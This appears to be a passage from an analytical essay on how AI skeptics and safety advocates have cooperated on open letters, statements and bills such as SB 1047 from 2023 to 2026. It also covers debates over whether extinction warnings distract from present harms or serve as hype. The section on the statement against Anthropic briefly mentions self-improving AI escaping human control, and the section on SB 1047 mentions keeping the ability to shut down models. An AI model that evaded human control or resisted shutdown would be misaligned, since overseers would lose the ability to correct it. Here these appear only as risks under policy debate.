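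Stix and Maas think this approach suits cases where people are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and a practical problem can't wait. They cite the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to a few concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues. This helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. But a few cases can't show how much unity mattered, and both superpowers had another reason to want the missile treaty, which spared them an expensive race.

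They warned that such an agreement may collapse suddenly when circumstances change, because nobody has examined the reasons behind it. People may also settle on one policy too early, when more argument would have led both sides to a better one. Or they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. All three risks have come up since 2023, as skeptics and safety advocates tried to work together on four open letters and a bill.

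### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave people several reasons to sign, from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity.

Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter. So did Marcus, who still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI. When a colleague asked whether the letter would create unjustified fears that AGI was imminent, Marcus answered that his beliefs hadn't changed, and that the real issue was that people already lacked control over existing AI. A Google researcher asked him where AI ranked among the world's dangers. Marcus replied that people should keep working on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

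People refused to sign the letter for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little, while the "Stochastic Parrots" authors objected to its talk of powerful digital minds. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he found the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign, but was happy that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be happy about it.

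Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. Signers agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the organizers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signers, which also included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun and Marcus did not sign, and Marcus was not very worried about extinction.

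Signers could disagree about the meaning of even a one-sentence statement. The headlines surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, because he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was a problem on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic.

### What happened when there was a bill

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage.

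The people who had signed the extinction statement a year earlier split over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement. Dario Amodei had signed too, but his company, Anthropic, would not support the original version. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says the company refused to back the bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and criticizes it for doing so. Legislators did drop a proposed state agency for the most advanced models, which was the part of the bill closest to Marcus's 2023 plan, and they limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

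The bill also won support from groups that had no particular stake in when AGI would arrive. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, as did the National Organization for Women. But LeCun and Andrew Ng, who doubt that AGI is near, campaigned against the bill. They feared that companies would stop publishing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them.

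Newsom vetoed the bill. Its milder successor, SB 53, became law a year later and mostly requires large developers to disclose information. Disclosure was easier to agree on than the earlier bill's rules on shutting down models and paying for disasters.

### A ban until two conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew an even more varied group. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signers. The Decoder reported that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. This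 time Mowshowitz joined them. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

The Center for AI Safety thought the new statement served the purposes of both 2023 letters, showing a broad consensus about the risks and calling for action. The institute's own polling supported this, with 64 percent agreeing with the statement's position and 5 percent favoring the status quo. But the action it called for was much vaguer than a six-month pause. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

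Skeptics who think superintelligence is 50 years away still have a reason not to sign a call to ban it, because officials would have to stop work on less capable systems that might lead to it. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may accept losing some useful AI to prevent it, but a skeptic sees only the loss.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar faced this problem when they wrote their bill in 2026, and Marcus opposed it. His doubts about measuring superintelligence apply to both the bill and the 2025 statement, but his objection to a permanent ban applies only to the bill, because the statement's signers wanted a ban that could end.

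### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

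Marcus signed the statement, as did Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Steven Pinker, who considers most such scenarios preposterous. Other signatories include the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI; Guillaume Verdon, whose accelerationist movement wants to build AI as fast as possible; Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that tests AI for present harms; and Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and LeCun are not among the prominent names on the statement's website, though that does not mean they refused to sign.

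Careful wording made the list of signers possible. The signers wrote that Anthropic *warns* that self-improving AI could escape human control, but they did not make that claim themselves, so Pinker could sign without believing it. A company that hurries toward a catastrophe it predicts is reckless if the prediction is right, and it is misleading the public if it doesn't believe the prediction.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is just as flexible. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed, accuses Anthropic of weakening safety laws, while defenders of open models suspect Anthropic of wanting laws so strict that only large companies could comply. Both groups can endorse the phrase. Neither complaint fits easily with the law Amodei outlined later that month, which would let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. But a company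 risks much less by proposing a law than by supporting a bill that is about to pass.

Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too. An accelerationist could hardly support that law, so the coalition would probably split quickly if Congress took it up.

The statement may still influence investors, job applicants or legislators, whatever they think about AGI. It had more than 1,000 signers within a week, but there is little sign that it deterred investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest initial public offering ever.

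### When such agreements hold

The more varied the supporters were, the less they usually had to agree on.

| Document | What supporters had to agree on | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training more powerful models for six months | Whether AGI was near |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The risk deserves high priority | How large it is and what to do about it |
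| SB 1047, 2024 | Specific duties for developers of the largest models | Why those models might be dangerous |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | Who decides when that changes |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe company | Whether AI needs stricter rules or looser ones |

Stix and Maas wanted agreements to stay close to concrete policies. By that standard, SB 1047 was the best of the five, even though it failed. The extinction statement and the statement on Anthropic were the weakest, because neither proposed a policy.

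An agreement is likely to last if new evidence about timelines would not turn either side against the policy. Incident reporting meets this condition, as do most of the policies that skeptics and short-timeline forecasters endorsed in the *Common Ground* article. A ban on superintelligence does not, because learning that AGI was 50 years away would remove most of the reason to accept the ban's drawbacks now.

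Another advantage of laws over open letters is that a law can outlast the coalition that passed it. Once a legislature has protected whistleblowers, the people who campaigned for the law can go back to arguing about AGI without undoing it. A pause, however, needs continuing support, because somebody has to decide every few months whether to extend it.

Safety advocates have also looked for allies who take no position on AGI timelines. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Teachers and actors have reasons to want limits on AI whether or not it reaches human level. But they may have priorities, such as protecting particular jobs, that neither Marcus nor Aguirre shares.

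### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some present-harm critics refuse to join these coalitions because they think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasized AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about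 immediate harms than about existential ones.

With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected even a fairly small loss of concern. But participants read only a few headlines, which differs from following the news for years. People can also worry about several issues at once more easily than a Senate committee can find time for hearings on all of them. The experiments are therefore good evidence about public opinion but provide little evidence about budgets or legislation.

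Swoboda and colleagues examined critics' usual argument about institutions. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

They found little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present harms still threaten a company's reputation.

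Swoboda and colleagues also pointed to Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. He might have done the reverse if talk of extinction had dominated California politicians' attention. But this is only one governor, and heavy industry lobbying may explain the veto better than concern for present harms does. One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the paper's conclusion.

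They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organizations were still getting funding. This is evidence that talk of existential risk hasn't been a large distraction from AI ethics, though interest and funding might have grown faster without the competition.

There is some evidence on the other side. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Critics feared that the fellows would distract legislators from present harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In that case a ministry with limited staff did choose between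 risks, but it chose crime and national security as well as catastrophe, so talk of extinction was at most part of the reason.

Congress has not put the risk of extinction ahead of present harms, as critics feared it would. It has passed no law aimed at preventing extinction, but it has passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with fake intimate images. A narrower worry is better supported: particular offices and funders have to choose between the two, and some of them neglect present harms when they do.

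Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, raised a related concern in September 2026, warning that discussions of new legal regimes should not distract from enforcing laws that already apply to AI. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) cites her as agreeing with Trump that existing law, with modifications, is enough. That goes further than her own words, since she also wanted any new efforts to proceed alongside enforcement. Marcus could accept her point without giving up his proposed agency.

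In a reply to the Nature editorial, the philosopher Huw Price, who later signed the statement on Anthropic, argued that the two kinds of risk need different standards of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could destroy humanity. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

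Price's principle is a good reason not to ignore extinction just because it is unlikely. But how to divide a budget also depends on how much good the money would do. A legislator might know how to reduce deepfake abuse but have no idea how to reduce the risk of extinction. Price wanted researchers to work on both kinds of risk, and thought the quarrel between the two camps was the real distraction.

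### Whether the warnings help the industry

Critics can also refuse to cooperate because they think warnings of catastrophe advertise the product. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He argued that many critics believe a company's boasts about its technology and present them as threats instead of promises. When a company claims that its product can control what people think, for example, the critic is horrified instead of checking whether it can. This makes the company look more powerful and draws attention away from duller problems.

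Marcus is less open to this charge than most people who warn about AI, since he has spent years arguing that the technology does less than its makers claim. But his warning that AI would sway elections came close to criti-hype. He assumed that convincing fakes would persuade voters, and so far there is little sign that they have.

By 2026 hardly anyone could still claim that the warnings were only a sales trick. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction. That same week Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put that risk at more than 10 percent over the next decade.

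Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that such people mean what they say, but thinks each warning sets off another round of marketing. He cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's remark that technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. The objection applies even to sincere warnings, because an honest warning can sell a product as well as a cynical one. Sincere warnings can also be inaccurate. Karpf notes that most AI safety researchers belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and believes its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

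Companies do have mixed motives. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he incorporated his AI company, xAI. In its announcement, CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. US securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so the warning in Anthropic's filing is not by itself evidence of hype. The claim of an advantage is stronger evidence, because no law required Anthropic to present the same danger as a selling point.

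Frightening the public about AI is a risky way to sell it because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, fear is likely to bring regulation sooner. Companies that wanted only to avoid rules would do better to call their products harmless, as tobacco companies did.

Marcus and Karpf draw different conclusions from the insiders' sincerity. Marcus argued in his September boycott essay that if people inside the companies think things are out of hand, that is another reason to slow down. Karpf partly agrees but warns against treating the insiders as allies. He thinks they consider themselves more rational than everyone else and therefore want the industry to regulate itself, or at least to write the rules that governments adopt.

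That is a fair worry about executives but too broad when applied to safety advocates. CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have bound the companies by law. Daniel Kokotajlo has asked senators to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the US government's support instead of a private deal among laboratories.

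Karpf's other objection is harder for either camp to answer. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI sensibly, and expects that rebuilding the government's expertise will take years. In the meantime, he would slow the industry by fighting its data centers. These local campaigns don't require agreement about AGI, since residents can oppose a data center because of its water use or their electricity bills. But they target data centers regardless of how carefully a company tests its agents, and a company that loses one site can often build at another.
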